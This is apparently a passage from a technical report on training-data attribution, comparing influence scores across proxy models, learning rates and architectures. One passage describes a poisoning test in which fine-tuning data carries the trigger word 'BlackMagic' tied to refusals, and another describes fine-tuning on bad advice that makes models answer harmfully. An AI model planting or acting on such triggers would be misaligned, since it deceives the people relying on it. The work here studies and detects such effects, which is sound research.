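The 35B model's figure for factual answers may be lower because many of its questions were more obscure. In the other rows, the two models' figures are close, even though their scores for individual documents barely correlate.

The top documents also overlap. Ruis and colleagues found 20 different documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, in the top 100 for at least one slope question. Eighteen were in the 7B model's top-100 lists and eight were in the 35B model's, so six must have been in both. Each model's lists for the 20 slope questions contain at most 2,000 of the 5 million documents, so if the two models' lists were unrelated, the expected number of these documents in both would be far below one. The six may have been influential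 for different slope questions in the two models, but they show that the rankings have more in common than the correlation suggests.

Two models can agree this much at the top even when their scores have a low overall correlation. Suppose that 1% of the documents are about mathematics, that under both models these documents score one standard deviation higher on average than the rest, and that all other variation is random and follows a bell curve. The two models' scores would then correlate at only about 0.01, because the shared pattern affects so few documents. Yet mathematical documents would make up about 38% of the top 50 under each model, or 38 times their share of the data. An auditor could correctly conclude from either model that mathematical documents matter most, but the specific mathematical documents at the top would usually differ between the two.

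This also explains how scores from small models can help predict how data affects a large model's overall performance, as Khaddaj and colleagues found, even when the scores for a single answer differ between models.

Both models could still share a bias. Ruis and colleagues included control questions that look mathematical but give the answer in the prompt, such as asking for a line's slope after stating that slope. Under both models, code and StackExchange were overrepresented in the top documents for these questions too. The same sources were overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores. The agreement about sources may therefore show which documents affect mathematical-looking text in general, rather than which ones teach a model to reason. The slope documents are more specific evidence because they contain the method the questions require.

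## Small models used to predict how data affects large ones

A developer who wants to know whether extra Wikipedia text would improve a large model rarely trains that model twice. Training two small models, one with the extra text and one without, takes far less compute, but the developer must then assume that the large model would respond in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption on language models and image classifiers. Their results are the strongest evidence that data affects small and large models in similar ways, and they seem hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.02 between the 7B and 35B models' scores.

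### Ten training sets and several model sizes

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models with about 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten datasets. Six were ordinary collections, including Wikipedia articles, books and Markdown files. Selection algorithms picked the other four from a large set of web pages, three to improve performance and one to harm it as much as possible.

Larger models also trained on more text, so compute grew much faster than model size. A 57M model had about 13 times fewer parameters than a 760M model and trained on about 13 times less text, so its training took about 175 times less compute.

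Across the ten training sets, the losses of the 57M models correlated highly with those of the 760M models on the six test sets. An appendix describes the small models in this comparison as having about 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute, so the size gap may have been smaller. The smallest models, with about 40 million parameters, used 370 times less compute than the largest. Their losses still tracked the large models' closely on four test sets, but less closely on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge.

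Some small models did no better than random guessing on HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, yet their losses still tracked those of the large models. This is possible because a model can raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% without choosing it more often, so its loss can change with the training data while its accuracy stays at chance.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) warns that a small proxy model can't be used to study a behaviour that emerges only in larger models. The small model's loss may still indicate which data would help with a task, but not the size at which a model will start to succeed at it.

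On most individual HellaSwag questions, the small and large models' losses also rose and fell together across the ten training sets, though this was less common on SQuAD. Khaddaj and colleagues compared ResNets with 0.7 million and 45 million parameters on four CIFAR-10 test images. They removed up to 10% of the training images, or between 25% and 75% of the images in the test image's class, and averaged the outputs of eight networks of each size. For each test image, the two sizes' outputs rose and fell together, roughly along a straight line. A small model can therefore predict how a large one will respond to a single query, at least when the change to the data is large.

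The ten training sets for the language models also differed greatly. A model trained on books will predict a novel better than one trained on Markdown files, whatever the models' size. A few large differences like this can produce a high correlation even if the small models rank several similar training sets incorrectly. The experiment compared losses after retraining, so it didn't test influence scores.

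### Scores from narrower image networks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested influence scores on ResNet image classifiers that differed only in width. They trained eight networks of each width and averaged their TRAK scores. They then measured how well each width's averaged scores predicted the losses of the widest network after retraining on random subsets of the data.

On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 when the scores came from the widest network itself and at least 0.19 when they came from narrower ones. The widest network had 181 million parameters and the narrowest about 242,000, a ratio that the paper rounds to 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell substantially only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

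These conditions favoured the proxies. Averaging eight networks removes much of the seed noise in a single proxy's scores. The networks also had the same depth and general design, and the experimenters scaled the training settings with μP, a scheme that makes networks of different widths behave more alike. The results may not hold for a proxy with fewer layers or separately chosen training settings.

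The paper also compares the scores more directly. For a few test images, it shows the training images ranked most helpful and most harmful at each width, and many of the same images appear at every width. An appendix reports the rank correlation between the scores from each pair of model sizes, for two image datasets and two language tasks, but only as coloured grids, and the text doesn't state or interpret the values. Even exact values for the language models wouldn't be comparable with the 0.02 for individual answers, because each score measures a passage's effect on performance over a whole task.

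### Choosing training data for a larger model

The third test used influence scores to choose pretraining data. Khaddaj and colleagues started with 80 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, and wanted to improve a 760-million-parameter model's performance on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a story's last word. They trained proxy models with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, three of each size. For each size, they estimated every passage's effect on the loss for thousands of sample questions and averaged the estimates. They then trained a new 760M model on about a tenth of the pool, the passages with the best averages.

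Models trained on the selected passages did much better than models trained on random ones, whatever the size of the proxy that selected them. The improvement began to shrink only when the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

Training the 125M proxy takes about 34 times less compute than training the 760M one, but the whole procedure takes only about six times less. Most of the compute goes into calculating and compressing gradients for 80 million passages, and the compute for that step falls only in proportion to model size.

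This is good evidence that scores from small models are useful for data selection, but selecting data is much easier than explaining a single answer. Selection only requires finding a good tenth of the pool, and averaging over thousands of questions cancels many of the errors specific to one question. Two proxy models could also select different passages that are equally useful. The paper's samples of the passages rated most helpful for SQuAD include a spiritualist's question-and-answer session selected using the 125M model, a nature quiz selected using the 350M model and a list of questions about city government selected using the 760M model. Other samples have no obvious connection to SQuAD.

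### How equally predictive scores can disagree

An LDS of 0.19 for the proxy and 0.21 for the target does not imply that their influence scores are nearly the same, as a little algebra shows.

Suppose a large model gives four training examples, A to D, scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, and a small model gives them scores of 1, 3, −2 and 0. The correlation between the two lists is 5/13, or about 0.38. The table shows the sum of the scores for every pair of examples.

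| Subset | Sum of the large model's scores | Sum of the small model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 4 |
| A, C | 3 | −1 |
| A, D | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 |
| B, D | −1 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | −2 |

The correlation between the two columns of sums is 10/26, which is also 5/13. The same holds for any two lists of scores when the subsets all have the same size. If there are n training examples with scores aᵢ and bᵢ, and each subset contains m of them chosen at random, the covariance between the two sums is

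[m(n − m) / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄)

Here ā and b̄ are the average scores. They appear because the subset size is fixed, so including one example makes the others less likely to be included, and only differences from the average matter. The factor in square brackets depends only on n and m. It also appears in the variance of each sum, so it cancels, and the correlation between the sums equals the correlation between the original lists.

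The second list can also be the true effects of the training examples on the target. If those effects are additive and retraining adds no noise, their sums equal the target's actual outputs, apart from a constant. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs then equals the correlation between the scores and the true effects.

If the target's own scores correlate with the true effects at p, and the proxy's scores correlate with them at q, the correlation between the two sets of scores must lie between

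pq − √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)) and pq + √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

With p = 0.21 and q = 0.19, the correlation between the target's scores and the proxy's can be anywhere from about −0.92 to nearly 1. If each list of scores is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The target's arrow is 78° from that of the true effects, and the proxy's is 79° from it. The two arrows can be as little as about 1° apart if they lean the same way from the true effects, which makes the scores almost identical. They can be as much as 157° apart if they lean in opposite directions, and then data that scores high on one model mostly scores low on the other.

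If the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated, the calculation from the first section gives a correlation of 0.21 × 0.19, or about 0.04. Two language models' scores could therefore show near-zero agreement even if each model's scores were equally useful for predicting the other's behaviour.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods of different types generally agreed little, even on the same model, and this was true across model families and sizes.

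The real agreement between the ImageNet scores is probably higher than 0.04. Their errors are unlikely to be completely unrelated, because both sets of scores come from TRAK and share many of their top images. Khaddaj and colleagues also note that randomness in retraining lowers the LDS. If the noise ratio were 3.43, as Vary and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, and one network were retrained per subset, an LDS of 0.21 or 0.19 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.44 or 0.40. Unrelated errors would then imply an agreement of about 0.18. Non-additive effects lower the LDS in a similar way.

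Averaging over queries can also hide agreement. Suppose both sets of scores had a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects for the same half of the queries and zero for the rest. Each set would average 0.2, and multiplying those averages would give an expected agreement of 0.04. Calculated separately, the expected agreement would be 0.16 for the first half and zero for the second, which averages to 0.08.

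The LDS also uses rank correlation, whereas the algebra is for ordinary correlation. This makes little difference to the sums, which are likely to follow a bell curve when each subset contains many thousands of images. An LDS of 0.21 would then correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.22. The difference could matter more for the individual scores, because a few extreme values can make the two correlations very different.

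### Single documents and whole sources

Averaging scores by source can make small differences between sources obvious even when they are almost invisible in the scores of individual documents. Suppose each score is the sum of two parts. One depends only on the document's source, is the same in both models, and has a standard deviation of 0.05 across sources. The other is specific to the document and the model, and has a standard deviation of 1. The two models' scores for individual documents would correlate at only about 0.0025.

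Averaging the scores of 10,000 documents from each source reduces the standard deviation of the second part from 1 to 0.01 but leaves that of the first part at 0.05. The correlation between the two models' source averages is then 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0001), or about 0.96, even though their scores for individual documents are almost uncorrelated.

Averaging influence scores across documents removes only errors that vary between documents. If one model gives high scores to all code because code produces large gradients in that model, averaging over more code files will not remove the error.

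In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a measurement that comes close to testing this for real data. They trained GPT2-Small (125 million parameters) and GPT2-Large (774 million) on 23 different training sets. At each of the first 2,000 steps, they computed the dot product between the gradients for the current training batch and a validation set, then added up the results. The total is much like the sum of TracIn scores for all the text used in those steps.

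The two models' totals for the 23 training sets had a rank correlation above 0.98 at low learning rates and above 0.8 at standard ones. Both are far higher than the 0.02 for individual documents, although the attribution methods, models and queries also differed. In particular, the validation set contains many passages, so the results are averaged over queries as well as over training documents.

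Seed noise also matters less when an experimenter replaces a whole source than when they remove a single document.

Scores can still partly carry over between documents of the same type. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on 5,900 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as careers. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They used gradient-based influence scores to choose which examples to remove, then fine-tuned again with four initialisations and three data orders.

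OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers about 45% of the time when trained on all the examples. Removing the highest-scoring 20% of the career examples reduced this to about 40%, while removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made little difference. The scores therefore reflected real differences between the examples, even though all of them were bad career advice.

Paulo and colleagues also used influence scores from one model to filter the training data for another, using models of several sizes and families. Scores from another model were partly effective, but each model's own scores worked best, and the most influential examples differed between sizes as well as families. Every test removed a large group of examples, so the results don't show that any single example has a similar influence on two models.

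Filtering can also fail when the influence scores come from the same model that is being trained. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used a model's own influence scores to choose 2.5% of its fine-tuning examples, then either deleted them or doubled their weight. Both changes had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. A failed deletion test on a large model is therefore weak evidence that a small model chose the wrong examples.

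### A change in learning rate can reverse the ranking

Comparisons between whole training sets are more reliable than comparisons between documents, but they still depend on how the small model is trained. Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-Small on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version with stricter limits on repeated phrases. They tried two learning rates, both close to the best value, with three seeds each. The original DCLM gave a lower validation loss and better results on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

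The ranking changed even though the model's size stayed the same, so it depended on more than the data and the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original DCLM does better at low learning rates because it contains more repetition.

They found a similar problem with six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality web text, this time in a model with a billion parameters. At a learning rate of 0.003, a 70:30 mixture seemed best. When they trained each mixture at its own best learning rate, the 70:30 mixture's loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50:50 mixture's.

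They explain the reversals by considering a single training step. If η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the training loss and v is the gradient of the validation loss, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η v·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here H is the curvature of the validation loss. The first term is the benefit predicted by the gradient dot product, and the second is how much the curvature reduces that benefit. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so it matters little at low rates but can dominate at high ones.

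The table gives an example with invented numbers. Dataset A has the better gradient dot product, but the loss curves more steeply in the direction A pushes the model.

| Dataset | v·g | gᵀHg | Change in loss at η = 0.01 | Change in loss at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 20 | −0.0090 | −0.025 |
| B | 0.8 | 8 | −0.0076 | −0.030 |

Dataset A reduces the loss more at the lower learning rate, and dataset B reduces it more at the higher one. The order changes at a learning rate of about 0.033. A full training run has many thousands of steps, and each one changes the gradients and curvature for the next, so the formula explains how a reversal can happen but can't predict exactly when it will.

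### Training proxies very slowly

Wang and colleagues propose training the proxy with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001 for language models. The proxy learns much less this way, but a developer only needs it to rank the training sets. Much lower rates can fail because the computer rounds tiny updates to zero.

They support the proposal with a proof for a simple network that has fixed, random weights in its first layer and learns only the second. If the network is wide enough, the learning rate low enough and the training long enough, its losses will rank two training sets in the same order as the best losses an infinitely wide network could achieve with them. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training labels contain no noise. It makes the remedy more plausible, but it doesn't cover transformers, which learn all their layers.

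The experimental evidence is stronger. Wang and colleagues completed more than 20,000 training runs with 23 training sets. Some were well-known collections, while others differed only in the mix of sources, the quality filter or the removal of repeated text. The target models were GPT2-Large and Pythia-1B. For each training set, they tuned the target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay to find its best result, because developers normally tune a large model for its data.

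At standard learning rates, the rankings from three types of small model had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned GPT2-Large. At low learning rates, all three correlations were above 0.92. Two of the three types came from a different model family from GPT2-Large. When GPT2-Small was used as a proxy for Pythia-1B, the correlation was above 0.95 at a learning rate of 0.00001.

Because of these differences, a developer who tried only the few training sets that a standard proxy ranked highest could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available. On many individual types of text and benchmarks, the standard proxies' rankings had near-zero or negative correlations.

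With a low learning rate, the other settings mattered less. Correlations stayed above 0.90 when the experimenters changed the proxy's batch size or weight decay. In a smaller test with 14 training sets, they stayed above 0.85 when the proxy trained on up to eight times the usual amount of text. Low rates also reduced variation between seeds, and the ranking settled early, with correlations already above 0.95 just over a quarter of the way through training.

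These results are compatible with the high correlations that Khaddaj and colleagues found. Their ten training sets were mostly very different, and they didn't tune the large model separately for each one. In the later experiment, many of the 23 training sets performed similarly, so small errors could change their order, and tuning the large model for each set could improve its result. A small model with ordinary settings may be good enough to compare books with Markdown files, but not two versions of the same web collection.

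The gradients were also less sensitive to the learning rate than the losses. At higher rates, the correlation with the tuned target's losses fell below 0.4 for the proxy's losses but stayed at about 0.88 for its total gradient dot products. This result is encouraging for influence scores, many of which use the same dot products, but it applies only to totals for whole training sets. The dot product also describes plain gradient descent, whereas the models used AdamW.

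Neither set of language experiments included a target model with more than about a billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues studied only models trained on each passage once. König and colleagues point out that experiments on small models can't by themselves establish whether the results will hold at a larger scale. They cite a case where developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, but also several studies where such predictions failed once the mix of training data changed.

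Training a proxy at a low learning rate helps a developer identify the training set that would be best after tuning. It is less useful to an auditor, who wants to know how the data affected a finished model trained at a particular, probably much higher, learning rate. At that rate, the curvature term may have changed which data helped most, and a proxy trained at a low rate would leave out most of that effect.

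## Proxy models with a different architecture from the target

Khaddaj and colleagues tested image proxies that had the same depth and general design as the target. But an auditor of a closed model may have to guess its design as well as its size. In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested how much a wrong guess matters. They took three models whose details they knew, treated them as hidden, and computed influence scores on proxies trained on the same data. They checked the scores against 50 retrainings of each target.

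### What the auditor knows about the target

Zhang and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a hidden model. At each level, the auditor trains a proxy and guesses the missing details.

| What the auditor has | Example | How the auditor builds a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture family and the target's outputs | GPT-3 | Guess the depth and width, then train on the data and, if useful, on the target's outputs |
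| Architecture family only | A model described only in a blog post | Guess the depth and width, then train on the data |
| The target's outputs only | Suno AI, a music generator | Guess the whole design, then train on the data and, if useful, on the outputs |
| Neither | A financial company's internal risk system | Guess the whole design, then train on the data |

At every level, the auditor has the target's entire training set. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption partly by pointing to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. An auditor can't train a proxy on a summary, but the assumption is more realistic for fine-tuning, where a customer often supplies the data.

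### Nine proxies for an image classifier

The first target was ResNet-9, trained on 5,000 photographs to tell cats from dogs. For each of nine proxy designs, Zhang and colleagues trained ten networks on random halves of the photographs and combined their gradients into one set of TRAK scores. They also retrained the target on 50 random halves and computed the LDS for 500 test photographs. The table shows six of the nine proxies.

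| Proxy | Parameters | LDS on the target | Share of the same-architecture LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (same architecture) | 4.8 million | 0.324 | 100% |
| ResNet-9-Deep | 11.0 million | 0.277 | 86% |
| TinyResNet | 73,000 | 0.212 | 65% |
| Plain convolutional network | 268,000 | 0.137 | 42% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 0.099 | 31% |
| Plain fully connected network | 197,000 | 0.052 | 16% |

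The last column is easier to interpret than the LDS itself. Each subset had only one retrained target, so seed noise probably lowered all the scores a good deal. But every proxy was scored against the same 50 retrained networks, so the noise should have lowered each score by about the same proportion.

Proxy size explains little of the pattern. TinyResNet has 1.5% of the target's parameters and keeps about two thirds of the LDS, while ResNet-18 has more than twice the target's parameters and keeps less than a third. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a proxy should match the target's architecture family as closely as possible, and that matching its size matters less.

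A proxy from the target's family isn't always accurate, though. Like other ResNets, ResNet-18 has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. The two plain networks lack these, but the plain convolutional network's scores were still more accurate than ResNet-18's. ResNet-9-Deep, which has almost as many parameters as ResNet-18, did much better. It keeps the target's layout and doubles the number of blocks in each stage, whereas ResNet-18 has an extra stage. An auditor who knew only that the target was a ResNet could have chosen a proxy with an LDS anywhere from 0.099 to 0.324.

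It's also unclear why ResNet-18 did so badly, because Zhang and colleagues never checked a proxy's scores against retrained copies of that proxy. TRAK might be inaccurate on ResNet-18 itself, or it might be accurate there but the same photographs might affect the two networks differently. Let p be the LDS of the proxy's scores on the proxy's own retrainings, and let r be the correlation between the true effects of the data on the two networks. If the errors in the scores are unrelated to the differences between the networks, and retraining noise is similar for both, the expected LDS on the target is

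p × r

If p for ResNet-18 were 0.32, as it is for ResNet-9, then r would be about 0.31, and the two networks would depend on quite different photographs. If p were only 0.10, r would be close to 1, and a better attribution method could solve the problem. Retraining ResNet-18 on the same 50 subsets would settle this with little compute. All nine architectures were trained for 20 epochs, which may have suited some better than others.

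Earlier evidence suggests that r can be high. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated influence on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from 2,000 training runs instead of from gradients. It measured how much training on one image raised the chance that a network would classify a test image correctly. Architectures with similar accuracy largely agreed on which pairs of images had high influence. If that holds more widely, some of the losses in the table come from TRAK's estimates rather than from real differences between the networks.

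But the comparison covered only the strongest effects. A training image counted as highly influential if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points, which few images are likely to do. Using thousands of runs also averaged out most of the seed noise. Architectures could agree on the high-influence pairs and still disagree about the many images with small effects, which together largely determine an LDS.

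The proxy tests used only TRAK for attribution, so it's hard to know how much the ranking of proxies depends on TRAK. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* found only moderate agreement between the full rankings that methods of the same type produced on the same model. Scores from another gradient-based method might therefore transfer between architectures better or worse than TRAK's do.

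### Proxies for music and text models

The second target was a six-layer Music Transformer trained on piano performances. A six-layer proxy had an LDS of 0.458, and a three-layer proxy did almost as well, at 0.448. With nine layers, the LDS fell to 0.287, 37% lower than with six, even though Zhang and colleagues changed only the number of layers.

Extra depth also lowered the LDS for ResNet-9-Deep, whereas a wider ResNet-9 did as well as the target's own architecture. Perhaps the scores are less accurate for the deeper network itself, as Basu and colleagues found for influence functions in deeper image classifiers. The nine-layer model may also have needed more training than the shallower ones. In either case, a larger proxy isn't necessarily safer. In the music test, an auditor who guessed three layers too many would have lost far more accuracy than one who guessed three too few.

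The third target was GPT-2, fine-tuned on about 4,700 passages from Wikipedia. With 124 million parameters, it was the largest of the three targets.

| Proxy for GPT-2 | Parameters | LDS on the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.169 |
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 0.165 |
| TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 3.7 million | 0.104 |

DistilGPT2 is a shortened version of GPT-2 trained to imitate the original, so an auditor can learn little from its success about proxies with no such connection to the target. The TinyStories model is much smaller than GPT-2 and was also pretrained on simple stories, so the test can't separate the effects of size and pretraining data. The same problem arises with larger models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports that Gemma3-4B responded differently from the other three open models to changes in its most influential examples, and suggests that differences in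 pretraining data may be the reason.

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, so an auditor can usually guess a closed chatbot's architecture family. The nine-layer result suggests that knowing the family may not be enough to choose a suitable proxy.

### Training the proxy to imitate the target

An auditor who can query the target can also train the proxy to copy its answers, a technique called knowledge distillation. Zhang and colleagues did this by minimising

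α T² D + (1 − α) L

L is the ordinary loss on the correct answers, and D measures how far the proxy's predicted probabilities are from the target's. The temperature T softens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. At T = 2, the value used in these tests, a prediction of 88% "cat" becomes 73%. Softening makes the differences between unlikely answers easier for the proxy to learn. The weight α was 0.99 for the image networks and 0.9 for the others, so the proxy learned mostly from the target's predictions.

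The imitation moved the proxies' outputs on the test data closer to the target's but hardly improved their influence scores. Across the 15 proxies for all three targets, the LDS rose for eight, fell for six and stayed the same for one, with an average gain of 0.003. ResNet-18's LDS rose from 0.099 to 0.105, while the plain convolutional network's fell from 0.137 to 0.118.

Zhang and colleagues point out that models with similar outputs can still have very different gradients. This is true even of models with identical outputs. Suppose models M and N each have three weights, a, b and c, and calculate

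output = a b x₁ + c x₂

In M, all three weights are 1. In N, a is 4, b is ¼ and c is 1. Both models output x₁ + x₂ for every input, so no query could tell them apart. Their gradients differ, however, and the gradient dot product between a training example x and a query q is

(a² + b²) x₁q₁ + x₂q₂

This assumes that both models' errors on x and q equal 1. The factor a² + b² is 2 in M and about 16.06 in N. With the query (1, 1), the two models rank two training examples in opposite orders:

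| Score | Example (1, 0) | Example (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, model M | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient dot product, model N | 16.06 | 3 |
| Influence function with damping of 10, model M | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Influence function with damping of 10, model N | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The dot products are correct, because a small training step on the example (1, 0) would change N's output on the query eight times as much as M's. A proxy that copies the target's current outputs may still respond differently from the target when trained on different data.

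An exact influence function would remove this disagreement. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the undamped scores are 1 and 3 in both models, because the steeper curvature in N cancels its larger gradients. This calculation leaves out the flat direction, in which a rises and b falls without changing the output. Heavy damping brings the disagreement back, as the last two rows show, because it adds the same amount to the curvature in every direction, whatever the scale of the weights. TRAK also corrects for differences in gradient size, but it probably removes only part of the difference because it uses compressed gradients, with only 512 numbers per photograph in the ResNet tests.

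The same thing can happen in real transformers. An attention head, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words to use, depends on the product of two weight matrices. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied one matrix by a constant and divided the other by the same constant, which changes the gradients but not the output. No predicted label changed in 66 tests on text classifiers, but in the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three.

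Kim ranked attention heads rather than training examples, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on influence scores. Kim also rescaled the weights deliberately. Eight public models had much milder imbalances between their paired matrices, and rescaling by factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would correct the imbalances. But two networks trained separately can differ in many other ways, and networks with different architectures don't have matching weights to rescale.

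Gradients from one model can still help trace the actions of an AI agent that runs on another. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) looked for the earlier step in an interaction that explained an action by GPT-4.1, a closed model. They combined the gradients of small open models with a measure of each step's relevance to the auditor's question. The best single proxy ranked the correct step first in 57% of cases. The parallel with training-data influence is only partial, because the experiment traced actions to text in the agent's prompt, all of which the proxy could read.

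### Fine-tuning the target instead of a proxy

Zhang and colleagues concluded that current methods can't attribute a model's behaviour to its training data when outsiders can see only its outputs. However, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, so a proxy is unnecessary for data the customer supplies.

*Daunce* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this access. The auditor fine-tunes many copies of the model on random subsets of the data, then records each copy's loss on every training example and on the query. A training example gets a high score if its loss tends to be low in the same copies where the query's loss is low. Under certain approximations, the covariance between the two losses is proportional to the influence function, so the auditor doesn't need gradients. On CIFAR-10, the LDS was only slightly lower without access to the model's internals.

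Pan and colleagues also tried the method on OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, including 500 poisoned ones that contained the word "BlackMagic" and had a refusal as the answer. When a new question with that word produced a refusal, the highest-scoring training examples consistently included poisoned ones.

That test is easy because the poisoned examples share both a rare word and an answer with the query. Pan and colleagues also present only sample queries for these models. The method needs the training examples themselves, so it can't find documents in a closed model's pretraining data that the auditor doesn't have.

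Fine-tuning the target could also help test scores for one finished model, which the LDS can't do. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who has only the final model in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They redefine the goal as measuring how sensitive that model is to each training example, and propose doing this by training the model further, with adjustments and averaging. A fine-tuning service might let an outsider run such a test on a closed model, though only for examples the outsider already has.

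### Scores from models that never trained on the data

An auditor may know a model's full design but not be able to afford to train a copy. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed scores on untrained networks with random initial weights. They tested four methods on handwritten digits and on the cat and dog photographs. TRAK's LDS was clearly above zero, and its scores improved as they used more untrained networks. Influence functions and TracIn did less well but still beat chance, while representer point selection was close to random.

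TRAK, influence functions and TracIn also helped to find labelling errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave wrong labels to a tenth of 1,000 training images, those images tended to get higher self-influence scores than the rest. In another test, they trained a small network on 500 images, removed the images with the highest scores for a query and retrained the network. When the scores came from an untrained network, removing these images changed the small network's answer more often than removing random images did, for all four methods.

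For GPT-2, scores computed on the model before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores computed after it. The difference may be partly chance, since the earlier proxy test gave 0.169 for the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning did not appear to improve the scores. Zhang and colleagues also used each set of scores to select the highest-scoring 60% of passages, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. Both selections gave a lower loss than a random one, by a similar amount.

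Scores from an untrained network can be useful because its gradients already contain the similarity between inputs that Charpiat and colleagues described, known as the neural tangent kernel. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses this kernel to build a simpler statistical model that stands in for the network. In extremely wide networks, the kernel barely changes during training, so an untrained network gives nearly the same similarities as a trained one. In ordinary networks the kernel does change, which may be why their untrained versions carry only part of the information.

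Another reason for the GPT-2 result is that the pretrained model was an unusually close proxy for the targets. All 50 retrained targets started from the same pretrained weights used to compute the scores, and fine-tuning lasted only three epochs. The gradients at those weights directly determine the first steps of each target's training. An auditor could use the starting weights as a proxy in the same way for a model fine-tuned from public weights, but not for a closed model whose starting weights only its developer has.

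## Agreement that comes from wording and format

The useful scores from untrained networks come mainly from similarities within the data, which are the same for every model. These similarities can make two models' scores agree regardless of what either model learned.

Keyword search is the extreme case. BM25, a standard ranking formula for search engines, scores a document higher the more of the query's words it contains, with extra weight for rare words and a correction for document length. It doesn't use a language model, so for a given query and answer its score agreement between any two models is exactly 1. It may find useful documents, but it can't identify one that influenced one model but not the other.

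A score that changes little from model to model is stable, but it is valid only if it correctly estimates a training example's effect on the model in question. The doubts about the most stable methods in K and Søgaard's poisoning test suggested that stable scores can be invalid. Two studies from late 2026 examined what affects gradient-based scores, one by varying the format of the answers and the other by removing known evidence from the training data.

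### Answer format in fine-tuning gradients

Content and format usually go together in fine-tuning data. Many tests of factual knowledge are multiple choice, for example, so a method that matched only the format would choose much the same examples as one that matched the knowledge. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by rewriting questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats. Four were multiple choice, with options labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4. The other three were True/False, Yes/No and JSON, a structured data format.

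They took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets and computed the gradient of the loss on each answer. For every two datasets, they averaged the gradient cosine over all pairs of examples. They then applied the psychologists' correction for unreliable tests, dividing this average by √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the average cosines between different examples within each dataset. If the raw average is 0.08 and both c₁ and c₂ are 0.2, the corrected figure is 0.4.

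The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same type of answer format, but about zero between versions of the same benchmark in two different types of format, no higher than between unrelated datasets. This pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held throughout the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models and after OLMo's later training stages.

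Shared words can't fully explain this result. The answers "B" and "2" have no token in common, and Kim and colleagues left out the parameters that represent individual tokens. But averaging over whole datasets hides anything specific to one question. At most 64 of the 4,096 pairs for two versions of a benchmark can involve the same question. Even if those pairs had a cosine of 0.3, they would raise the raw average by only about 0.005. The experiment therefore shows that maths questions have no common gradient direction across formats, but it doesn't show that gradients lack information about individual questions.

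Format also affected which examples a real selection method chose. LESS had ranked a pool of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples for each of three target benchmarks, and its developers had published the top 5%. Kim and colleagues labelled these examples by answer format. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation in the selection | Approximate share of the selection |
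|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

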